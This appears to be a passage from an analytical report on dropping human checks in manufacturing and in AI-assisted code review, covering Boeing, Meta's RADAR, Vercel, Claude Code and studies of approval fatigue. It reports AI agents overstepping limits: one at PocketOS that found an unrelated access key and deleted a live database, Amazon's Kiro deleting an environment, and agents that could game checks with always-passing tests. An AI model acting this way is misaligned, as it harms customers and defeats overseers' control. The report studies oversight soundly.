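The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that four bolts meant to hold the door plug in place were missing. According to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), workers at Boeing's plant in Renton, near Seattle, had opened the plug on 18 September 2023 to repair rivets. Someone closed it the next day without the bolts, when none of the specialists who were supposed to close it was on duty.

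Boeing's procedures required an inspection after the door plug was reinstalled. NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) explains that anyone who disturbs a part that has already passed inspection must create a removal record, which lists the work and approvals needed to put it back. Nobody created one for the plug, so no inspector knew to check it. Workers had been failing to follow the removal instructions properly for at least ten years, and Boeing's attempts to fix this hadn't worked.

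The NTSB gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide enough training, guidance and oversight for workers to follow the removal process. It also blamed the FAA for not making sure that Boeing fixed a recurring problem. The full finding, in NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, doesn't mention the inspection cuts of 2019. An FAA manager told the NTSB that the cuts "could have been impactful" for safety or quality, but this was an opinion about Boeing's planes in general.

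The accident therefore suggests that formally keeping a human checkpoint isn't enough. An inspector who waits for a record before checking work can't catch work that nobody records, and more inspectors would have helped only if one had happened to look at the plug. The accident is poor evidence about what happens when a firm abolishes a checkpoint.

### Inspectors return, and production slows

Within two weeks, Boeing announced more inspections at its own plants and at Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier in Wichita, Kansas, that made the 737's body. Boeing's staff there would check the door plug and more than 50 other points. Boeing also invited airlines to send their own inspectors to its factory. By then Boeing had about 3,600 inspectors, 20% more than before the pandemic.

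The FAA sent about 35 people to audit 737 production for six weeks. They recorded 97 apparent breaches of the rules at Boeing and 21 at Spirit, and found one workshop with no quality inspector. The FAA still let workers in some workshops that make parts inspect their own work. It conceded that this looked like a conflict of interest, but thought it could work with the right training and surveillance.

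More checks don't necessarily help if people are too rushed to follow the rules. In a Boeing survey in May 2024, only 47% of factory staff answered favourably when asked whether their teams kept up standards despite schedule pressure. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) reports that the FAA did more than 300 audits in three years, when its rules required only 54. But inspectors usually chose what to look at from their own experience and rarely came outside the first shift on weekdays, so the audits were far from a random sample.

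The strongest measure was the FAA's cap on 737 MAX production at 38 planes a month. Boeing had built up to 52 a month in 2018. The cap probably cost Boeing less than the difference suggests, since the company hadn't fully recovered from the pandemic. But it made lower quality expensive, because Boeing couldn't earn more by building faster until the FAA was satisfied.

In May 2026 the FAA approved a 737 production rate of 47 a month, according to Catchpole and Shepardson (2026) in *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*. Boeing then found that rate hard to reach. EconoTimes' *Boeing Delays Stable 737 Output at 47 a Month Into 2027* (2026) reports that Boeing will need until 2027 to show that it can sustain the rate, and that it expects to miss its target of 500 deliveries in 2026. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* attributes the delay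 to slow wing production. The FAA still oversees production to some extent. As of late November, Boeing still had to pass an audit before it could deliver planes from a new 737 line, according to Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*.

Boeing's *Strengthening Safety & Quality*, a web page updated in July 2026, reports that defects in assembling the 737's body have fallen by an average of 40% from their 2025 level. It credits extra inspection points where the work takes place and a new approval process. Unfinished jobs on 737s leaving the factory have halved since March 2024. The fall in defects is encouraging because more inspection often raises the number recorded at first, as people find faults they used to miss. But Boeing doesn't give the underlying counts. It also tracks faults that get past its factory checks and turn up shortly before delivery, but gives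 no figure for them on the page. That figure would be better evidence of whether the inspections work.

A Boeing executive told The Spokesman-Review in 2025 that the company would eventually like to drop one of its new checks, once data showed that inspectors were catching mistakes earlier in production. The check is a final inspection of each 737 body in Wichita before it travels to Renton, where repairs are harder and cost more. About a dozen workers in Renton still search each body for defects when it arrives, according to Oman Observer's *Boeing tackles quality with a 'war on defects'*.

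Dropping the final check because defect counts are falling could be sensible, but Boeing also relied on falling counts in 2019. The decision will be sounder this time if people with no stake in the result count the defects.

### Xiaomi's phone plant

The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi went further than either firm. In 2024 it announced that a new factory in Beijing's Changping district could run around the clock with almost nobody on the production floor. It said the plant could make ten million phones a year, or about one every three seconds.

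Like Fanuc's figures, these measure output, not quality. To judge whether removing people made the phones better or worse, one would need to compare the factory's yield, or the share of its phones that shipped with defects, with the same figure for a similar factory with workers.

The phones may well be fine. Most of a phone's parts are small and rigid, unlike Tesla's mats, and a factory makes the same model in huge numbers. A machine can also switch on every finished phone and test its screen, cameras and radio, so the factory can still check each phone without a human inspector. Those tests would miss some faults, such as a battery that will swell after a year, but a human inspector would probably miss them too. Engineers still have to maintain the machines and decide what to test.

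### How long it took to change course

| | First clear warning | Change of course | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Model 3 line | Output for July–September 2017 | April 2018 | About six months |
| Boeing, electrical grounding jobs | Audit of October–December 2018 | By January 2019 | Weeks |
| Boeing, inspection cuts as a whole | FAA letters of November 2017 | Some checks back by 2020–21, FAA satisfied in 2023 | Three to six years |

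Boeing and Tesla got their warnings at almost the same time. Musk told investors about the trouble with the machines on 1 November 2017, and the FAA wrote to Boeing on 8 November. Musk publicly admitted the mistake within six months, but fourteen months after the FAA's letter Boeing was showing a reporter around the factory to promote its plan.

So Boeing had enough information to act sooner. But the FAA's letters didn't stop production, and dropping a check saved time and money immediately, while any fault that escaped might not appear for years. Tesla, by contrast, lost sales every week its machines didn't work. A visible loss doesn't guarantee a quick response, since GM also saw its robots fail in the 1980s and still took years to retreat. But Tesla was smaller than GM and had much less money to spend on waiting for the machines to improve.

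Boeing's grounding jobs are the most hopeful case because nobody had to persuade Boeing to restore inspections. The company had set the pass mark in advance, auditors from another department did the counting, and a failed audit automatically brought the inspectors back. Boeing's other cuts had no comparable trigger, so the union and the FAA had to contest them case by case.

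## Code merged without human review, 2025 to 2026

Most software firms that stopped approving each release still had a colleague read every change before it was merged into the main program. That worked while people wrote code slowly enough for other people to read it. By 2026, AI agents were writing much of the code at some firms, and reviewers couldn't keep up.

### More code than people could read

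*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that over one year the number of significant lines in a typical change merged by a person rose by 105.9%. The number of changes submitted per developer each month also rose by 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of that increase. Together, these figures imply about three times as much code per developer (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

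A survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, suggests that review backlogs are common. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the survey reached 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished it. Forty-five percent named the capacity to review code as the single biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 67% said that pull requests had grown larger. Reviews had become slower according to 38% and faster according to 25%. The sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and had an obvious interest in these answers, but figures from Meta, which doesn't sell it, show the same backlog.

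In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-written code before merging it. When reviewing, some 58% understood the intent of AI-written changes but not every detail, and another 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests.

Most firms still required human review before merging code, but review was slow and had become less thorough. Meta responded by dropping it for the changes it judged safest.

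### How Meta's RADAR works

Meta's system is called RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review ("diff" is Meta's word for a proposed change). It approves some changes by itself and sends the rest to people.

RADAR first excludes open-source code, code covered by financial reporting law, and anything that needs an additional review. Its other eligibility conditions depend on who or what wrote the change. Some changes come from programs that apply one fixed rule everywhere, for example to replace an outdated function. People can approve such a rule once, and RADAR then accepts the resulting changes without examining each one.

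Other changes come from an AI agent called RACER, which does routine jobs such as deleting unused code. It follows written instructions, called a runbook, for each type of job. A runbook qualifies only if enough of its changes have been merged in the past 60 days, with no production incidents, few reverts and few rejections by people. Each runbook also has a daily limit, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or touch sensitive areas.

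The second stage is a risk score from a version of Meta's Llama language model, which predicts how likely a change is to cause a production incident (Meta, 2025). Meta originally used the score to let safe changes through during code freezes, when developers otherwise had to wait. RADAR uses the score to rank changes and accepts only those below a threshold.

| Who or what wrote the change | Usual risk threshold | If the change passes every stage |
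|---|---|---|
| Program applying an approved fixed rule | None | It lands without a review of the individual change |
| AI agent using a runbook with a strong record | Safest 50% | It lands after a delay in which a person can reject it |
| Other AI agents | Safest 20% | It lands after a delay in which a person can reject it |
| Person | Safest 5% | The author can land it at once, and a colleague reviews it later or not at all |

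The threshold is stricter for people than for agents, probably because the agents' jobs are narrow and repetitive. Each organisation within Meta can choose its own thresholds. One has set its threshold for bots so loosely that the score has almost no effect, so the decision depends on the next stage.

In that stage a language model reads the change itself. It approves the change only if its confidence is at least eight out of ten and every part belongs to a safe category, such as new tests or tidier formatting. Any sign of risk, such as a logic error or a security hole, sends the change to a person. The change must also pass automated tests and other fixed checks before it is merged.

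Meta has replaced the requirement to approve AI agents' code changes with a power to halt them. RADAR still requires review of changes written by people, but only after they have landed, and it waives that review for changes that pass a stricter set of tests.

### What RADAR's results show

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 code changes and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%. At its peak, it reviewed about 25,000 a day.

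Meta doubled the range of changes that RADAR could accept, from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. The approval rate afterwards reached 60.31%, but Adams and colleagues don't give the earlier rate, so the size of the gain is unknown. They conclude that the wider range increased automation "without degrading safety". Their evidence is weak, because the safety figures pool all 535,000 changes from before and after. If the newly admitted changes made up a fifth of the total and failed three times as often as the rest, the overall failure rate would rise by only 40%. Meta also changed other parts of RADAR during the rollout, which makes the threshold's effect even harder to isolate.

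At Meta, changes reviewed by RADAR were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. RADAR is designed to pick the changes least likely to cause trouble, so these ratios don't show that removing reviewers is harmless. They are also rates per change *reviewed*, and RADAR didn't land 38% of those. If the changes it didn't land caused no reverts or incidents, the rates per landed change would be about 1.6 times as high, which would still put incidents at about a thirtieth of the rate for other changes.

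A footnote in the paper may be better evidence than the ratios. Meta's experts reviewed the incidents by hand and, though the wording is awkward, seem to have concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This conclusion is more persuasive because faults usually look easier to spot in hindsight. But the experts were judging their own employer's system, and the paper doesn't report the number of incidents.

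The paper also reports that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%". That can't be right as written, because a 100% cut would bring the time to zero. The newsletter DX takes it to mean 3.3 times faster, or a cut of about 70%. It could also mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, which would be a cut of about 77%. Adams and colleagues don't give the times themselves, so nobody outside Meta can work them out.

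Time spent in review fell by only 35%, so much of the saving may have come from other steps, such as merging approved changes automatically. Simple changes would probably also close faster than complicated ones even if people reviewed both.

### Forty harmful changes in the low-risk group

How much could selection alone explain? Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of the ones that cause incidents. Apply that to 100,000 changes, of which 100 are harmful:

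| | Changes | Harmful changes | Harmful per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 60 | 6 |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 40 | 0.44 |

The unflagged changes are 13.5 times safer than the flagged ones before anyone has reviewed either group. RADAR is more selective than this example because it excludes some types of code, usually accepts at most the safest half, and then has a language model read the change. Good selection alone might produce an incident rate roughly one-fiftieth as high, whether or not human review helps.

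The example also shows why a firm would want to stop reviewing the unflagged, low-risk group even though it contains 40 of the 100 harmful changes. A reviewer would have to read an average of 2,250 unflagged changes to encounter one that is harmful. If reviewers catch half the harmful changes they see and each review costs $50, the firm spends $225,000 per harmful change caught in this group, compared with about $17,000 in the flagged group. Under the break-even rule, a firm whose typical incident costs $100,000 should review the flagged changes and merge the rest without review.

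That firm would also accept the 20 incidents in the low-risk group that its reviewers could have prevented, and its users would bear any costs not included in the $100,000.

### A closer comparison at Vercel

A fairer test would compare low-risk changes that skipped review with low-risk changes that were reviewed. The web-hosting company Vercel ran almost exactly this test in the code repository that contains its marketing site, sign-up pages and customer dashboards, and described it in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*.

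Vercel previously required a person to approve every pull request. It found that 52% of approvals came with no comments and that reviewers had approved 18% of pull requests in under five minutes. It then had a language model label each change as high or low risk, for about five cents each. Changes to payments, logins, security or stored data count as high risk and still need a person's approval, as does any change to more than about a hundred files. The labels had no effect at first. Vercel spent about three weeks correcting them before showing them to its engineers, and only after that let low-risk changes merge without approval. It also decided in advance to end the trial if the revert rate tripled. Boeing's audit of grounding jobs had a similar trigger.

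Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, and two of the 513 that engineers chose to have reviewed. It concludes correctly that skipping review made no measurable difference, but the trial was too small to detect a modest one. Even if review had no effect, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group by chance about one time in five. Vercel's upper limit for the true revert rate of unreviewed changes is 0.6%, about 1.5 times the 0.39% it saw among reviewed changes. Engineers may also have asked for review when they felt less sure of their work, which would make the reviewed group riskier to begin with.

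The speed gains were much easier to see. The average time to merge across all changes fell from 29 hours to 10.9. Reviewers also reached large, high-risk changes sooner, after 9 hours instead of 24.7, because each had about five pull requests a week to read instead of 13. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. If dropping some reviews improved the others this much, the program may have become safer overall.

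The classifier's mistakes are the main worry. It labels 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high risk, so roughly one in 13 of these changes is labeled low risk. A list of protected files, which always need human approval, should catch some of these mistakes. Human approval isn't reliable either. The trial's only rollback involving an incident followed a change that the classifier had flagged as high risk and a person had approved.

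Vercel has made the arrangement permanent in that program and is extending it to others.

### The Claude Code team's limit of one person

Claude, Anthropic's AI, writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Wang (2026) writes in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and without any rise in reverts or incidents. Ordinary code review needs at least two people, so under this aim many changes would merge without a second person looking at them.

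Claude first tests its work, and then a second agent, which took no part in writing the change, reviews it. Once someone submits the pull request, several agents look for bugs in parallel and others vote on whether each suspected bug is real. Other checks cover security. Any unresolved finding blocks the merge.

A classifier then decides, based on risk, whether the change needs zero, one or two human approvals. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, notes that some parts of the program always need a person's approval, including billing, the files that control automated tests, and the updater that installs new versions on users' computers. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. Including the updater makes sense because, if it broke, Anthropic might be unable to send out a fix. After merging, most changes go to Anthropic's own staff first and then through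 a staged release.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If the number exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more pull requests, because 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Users affected by faulty updates care about that total as well as the rate, though some reverts happen before a change reaches any user.

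The lower rate is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of using fewer human reviewers. During those months the team may also have used better models, improved its AI reviewers and made smaller changes, any of which could reduce reverts. Anthropic also sells this kind of review. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that in November the company launched Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests.

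At Anthropic, the realistic alternative to AI code review was probably a hurried look by a colleague. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, reports that code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that many pull requests got only a skim. Before Anthropic added AI reviewers, only 16% of pull requests received substantive comments.

paddo's main objection is that every reviewer in the process is Claude, so all of them may miss the same bug. The blogger therefore has other companies' models review changes after Claude has done so. In the blogger's logs, 29 of 51 such reviews found a serious bug that Claude, on a second look, accepted as real. One of these bugs counted a refund twice, and another let one user read another's files. These are one developer's logs, and the sample is less varied than it sounds, because a single large change accounts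 for 12 of those 29 reviews, and the 44 serious bugs they found came from only about ten changes. Some of the bugs may also have entered the code between the two reviews. Even so, other models kept finding serious bugs in work that Claude had passed, which suggests that a clean report from one model is weak evidence that a change is safe.

AI reviewers can also fail to stop. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

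The same article highlights the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the program in their head. Review used to help people build that picture, because they learned how the program works by reading colleagues' changes, much as a paint inspector learns about the paint line. Adams and colleagues raise the same concern about RADAR. They think Meta loses little knowledge at present because the changes RADAR handles are so routine, but warn that this could change as it takes on more. The revert rate wouldn't reflect the loss until something broke and nobody knew why.

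### StrongDM bans human review

StrongDM sells software that controls which employees can use which of a company's systems. In July 2025 it set up a three-person team whose rules forbid people to write or review code. In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) describes a visit to the team that October. Willison borrows the term "Dark Factory" for this way of working, which is the software version of Fanuc's lights-out plant.

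The team needed another way to tell whether the code worked. If agents write both the program and its tests, they can cheat by writing a test that always passes. StrongDM therefore writes "scenarios" that describe what a user should be able to do, and often stores them where the coding agents can't see them. A scenario might involve a new employee who needs access to a shared folder on their first day. Other agents act out the scenarios, and a language model estimates the fraction of attempts that would have satisfied the user.

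StrongDM's software has to work with outside services such as Slack and Google Drive, which limit how often they can be used. So the team had agents build imitations of six of these services. The team can now run thousands of scenarios an hour on the imitations, including failures too dangerous to try on the real services.

People still decide what the software should do, and the separate scenarios do part of the work of a testing department. A fault can get through if no scenario covers it or if an imitation of a service behaves differently from the real one. At CrowdStrike, a fault got through because all 12 automated tests used the same wildcard, so none of them covered it.

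The StrongDM team's guideline was to spend at least $1,000 a day on AI per engineer, or about $20,000 a month. Willison thought the method would be much less interesting if it really required that much. The money paid for writing code as well as testing it, but StrongDM clearly wasn't trying to save money on checking, because it ran far more tests than a person could.

Willison was impressed by the working demonstrations but surprised that a team would build security software this way. A fault in such software could let an intruder into a customer's systems, so the customer would bear much of the loss. The demonstrations show that the method can produce working programs, but judging the ban on review would require comparing how many defects reached customers with how many did in similar software that people had reviewed.

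### Amazon's disputed outages

Amazon had two embarrassing episodes within a few months, and it disputes much of what the press reported about both.

The first was in mid-December 2025, when engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, the Financial Times reported. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption, according to GeekWire's summary. The newsletter Last Week in AWS identifies the system as a tool that customers in mainland China use to track their spending. Amazon replied that the event had little impact, that no customer had asked about it, and that badly configured access controls can cause such a problem with any tool.

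The cause is disputed, but Amazon acknowledges that it added safeguards afterwards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. This is a rare case from 2025–26 of a firm publicly adding a human checkpoint after an AI agent did damage.

The second episode affected shoppers directly. In early March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week, Fortune (2026) reports. In the worst, people couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, and The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describe the internal documents that the Financial Times obtained. Amazon's version is very different:

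| | Leaked documents, as the Financial Times reported them | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | "Gen-AI assisted changes" were one factor in a "trend of incidents" | Only one incident involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code |
| Underlying cause | New uses of AI without established safeguards, among other factors | In the one incident involving AI, a user error that Amazon's systems allowed to spread too widely |
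| Senior sign-off | Junior and mid-level engineers now need it for AI-assisted changes | No such requirement |

According to Fortune, someone deleted the reference to AI from the internal document before the meeting to discuss it. They could have been trying to hide an embarrassing cause or remove a mistake. Amazon points out that the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims.

The two accounts of the cause may differ less than they seem to. An engineer can break a system by acting on an AI's bad advice without using any AI-written code, and a firm could call that an "AI-assisted change" or a user error. The accounts of the sign-off rule are harder to reconcile. Managers may have proposed the rule and then dropped it, or the Financial Times may have misread a narrower one. Amazon's denial is specific, and thousands of its engineers would know if it were false, so it seems unsafe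 to count this as a case of a firm restoring human approval.

Removing reviewers is also a doubtful explanation for the outages. The Decoder notes that Amazon had always reviewed code, so if an AI-assisted change did cause an outage, a human reviewer probably missed the problem. Such an outage would be as much evidence against relying on ordinary review as against dropping review. Amazon was also laying off thousands of staff at the time, including 16,000 in January, but nobody has shown that the layoffs were connected to the outages.

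### PocketOS loses its database

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes car-rental software. The company's founder, Jer Crane, reported that the agent, the coding tool Cursor running a Claude model, was doing a routine task in a test environment when its login details didn't work. It searched for another way in, found an access key in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held both the live data and the most recent backups.

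Customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that used PocketOS, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane's company helped the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data, so the lasting damage was much smaller than it first appeared.

Code review couldn't have prevented this deletion, because the agent never submitted a pull request. It sent the command straight to Railway, the hosting company. Railway could have guarded against this by requiring a person to confirm the deletion or by delaying it long enough for someone to cancel it. Kiro's deletion at AWS was similar. RADAR and the Claude Code team's process control which code gets merged, so they offer little protection from an agent that already has credentials for a live system.

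### Following the code after it merges

Individual accidents can't show whether AI-written code usually causes more trouble, so some researchers have looked at larger samples. Faros AI, a firm that measures the work of software teams, collected data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Osmani reports in *Agentic Code Review* that as teams went from low to high use of AI, developers merged many more pull requests, but "code churn" rose by 861%. Churn usually measures how much code developers rewrite or delete soon after writing it.

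An increase of that size means nearly ten times as much churn. Some of the increase must come from having more code to rewrite, and some may be harmless, since developers have less reason to get code right the first time when an agent can redo it in minutes. In factory terms, this looks more like a fall in yield than a rise in escaped defects. But Osmani, who also helped write the Claude Code team's account of its process and has little reason to criticize AI, reads the data as showing that AI lowers quality as well as raising output.

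*Will It Survive?* (2026), by Musfiqur Rahman and Emad Shihab, reports more favourable results. They followed more than 200,000 pieces of code in 201 open-source projects and compared those written by agents with those written by people. The share of lines later changed was 15.8 percentage points lower for agent-written code, and the chance of a change at any given time was 16% lower. Of the changes to agent-written code, 26.3% were meant to correct a fault, compared with 23.0% for human-written code. Rahman and Shihab describe the difference in purpose as small.

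The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Faros measured whole teams as they adopted AI, while Rahman and Shihab followed particular pieces of code. Survival is also an imperfect sign of quality, because developers leave code alone when it works, but also when it is unimportant or when nobody understands it well enough to change it.

Neither study separates human-reviewed code from the rest, so neither can show what the reviewers contributed. Vercel's trial comes closest, but Vercel chose its 671 unreviewed changes for their low risk. Most firms don't collect the data they would need to repeat even that trial. In the LeadDev survey, 30% of respondents said their organisations tracked AI use in tokens, but only 22% said theirs tracked how many defects reached live systems.

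## Why people approve AI output without checking it

A firm can keep a person checking output long after that person has stopped catching faults. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why better machines make this more likely. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Monitoring a machine and taking over when it fails are both harder than they look. An experienced operator adjusts an industrial process in a few moves, while a beginner overshoots back and forth. But physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for a year may perform like a beginner. Diagnosing a fault takes mental skills that also need practice. Even a motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. The machine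 also tends to fail in unusual conditions, when the operator most needs to be sharp. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the most investment in operator training, roughly the opposite of what a firm hopes for when it buys a machine to save labour.

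### What it costs to buy attention

Bainbridge's operators struggle to stay alert even when they try. In their 2025 paper, *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*, Wharton business school professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon asked whether people have any reason to make the effort. Knowledge at Wharton summarises the paper in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) restates and extends its model.

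An AI gets a share p of items wrong. A worker sees each output and decides how hard to check it. The firm can't observe the worker's effort, only whether the finished item is right, and it can't pay the worker less than zero. A worker who checks nothing will still hand in correct work most of the time.

In the earlier break-even example, a check costs $3, catches 80% of faults and saves the firm $500 for each fault it catches. Suppose the $3 is the worker's own effort, and the firm pays the worker a bonus R for every correct item. If p is the probability that an item is faulty, checking raises the worker's expected bonus by 0.8 × p × R, so the worker checks only if that amount is at least $3.

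| AI's error rate | Loss that one check prevents | Bonus per correct item needed to get a check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $40 | $37.50 |
| 1% | $4 | $375 |
| 0.1% | $0.40 | $3,750 |

At a 10% error rate, the bonus is just worth paying. At 1%, a check that prevents $4 of loss is still worth buying for $3, but getting one through the bonus costs at least about $375. The break-even rule assumed that a firm that pays for a check gets one. In this example, as errors become rarer, that assumption fails well before the check itself stops being worthwhile.

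Spot checks don't solve this, because a firm that verifies one item in ten must pay ten times the bonus on each item it verifies. Better-designed pay rules might help a lot. Yin and colleagues prove only that pay under such rules must rise at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p. That logarithm triples between the top and bottom rows of the table, while the simple bonus rises a hundredfold.

The result also depends heavily on the rule that pay can't go below zero. At a 1% error rate, a firm that fined the worker $375 for each error that got through would collect an average of only 75 cents per item in fines, so it could get each item checked for $3.75 in wages. Few people would sign such a contract, but the threat of losing a good job or a professional licence works in a similar way. The model therefore probably fits a freelancer labelling data better than a surgeon.

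Knowledge at Wharton lists three things a firm might rationally do instead: hold back the better AI, drop the checker and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. There is some evidence for the last option. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés, and those who had the better AI put in less effort and judged the applicants less accurately. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) reaches a similar theoretical result, in which effort falls abruptly once the AI passes a certain level of reliability.

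Yin and colleagues propose planting errors to give workers a reason to check. If the firm makes 5% of outputs wrong on purpose and pays $75 for each one the worker corrects, checking earns the worker an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $75 = $3 per item, however rarely the AI fails on its own. They tested this on simulated workers who respond exactly as the theory predicts, so how well real people would respond is still unknown. Planting errors also can't make a checker worth employing when checking costs the firm more than it saves. In the bottom row of the table, the firm would still be spending $3 to prevent 40 cents of loss.

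### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Coding agents have produced the best data on how people behave when asked to approve an AI's actions. Anthropic's Claude Code long asked its users for permission before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

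A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people aren't checking, since most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve those too. So Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more requests.

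The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and people are probably more careful on their own machines. Anthropic was also about to make auto mode the default on several of its plans and had that decision to justify. But users would need to be more than six times as careful as the testers to match the automated check.

The testers caught only six dangerous commands that the automated check missed. Together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the automated check alone.

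Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A careful person might also do better than the automated check. An earlier version let through 17% of 52 real cases of agents overstepping, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The check hands control back to the user after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

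A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already began with permission requests switched off. Cursor, which makes a rival agent, gives the same explanation as Anthropic. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

Experienced users still pay attention when they let an AI agent act without approval. According to jc-aiwiki, a website that summarises an earlier Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code proceed without asking them first about 20% of the time, while those with 750 or more sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. They seem to rely less on approving actions in advance and more on stopping the agent when needed, which may well be a better use of their time.

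Reviewers of finished code also become more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests in open-source projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and requests for changes halved. Comments per review fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient about all code.

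Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers commented less as they approved more. That inference is shaky, since reviewers would also comment less if the code had improved. The agents received updates during those months, and the study has no direct measure of whether their code got better.

Some approval requests don't give even an attentive reader enough information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what would happen. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed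 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn tool makers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. They also cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. When an agent exceeded its authority, a person had usually approved the action explicitly.

### Wrong advice and fading skills

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms: overlooking a problem that the system didn't flag, and acting on the system's bad advice. The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is.

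Professionals also accept wrong output from machines. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time, even though the information they needed to catch the machine's mistake was in front of them. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment on reading mammograms, in which inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes another randomised study, in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and showing them a visual explanation of the advice didn't remove the effect.

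Experiments like these contain far more bad advice than a good AI would give, since otherwise the researchers would have little to measure. They show how people respond to bad advice, but people who rarely get it may do worse.

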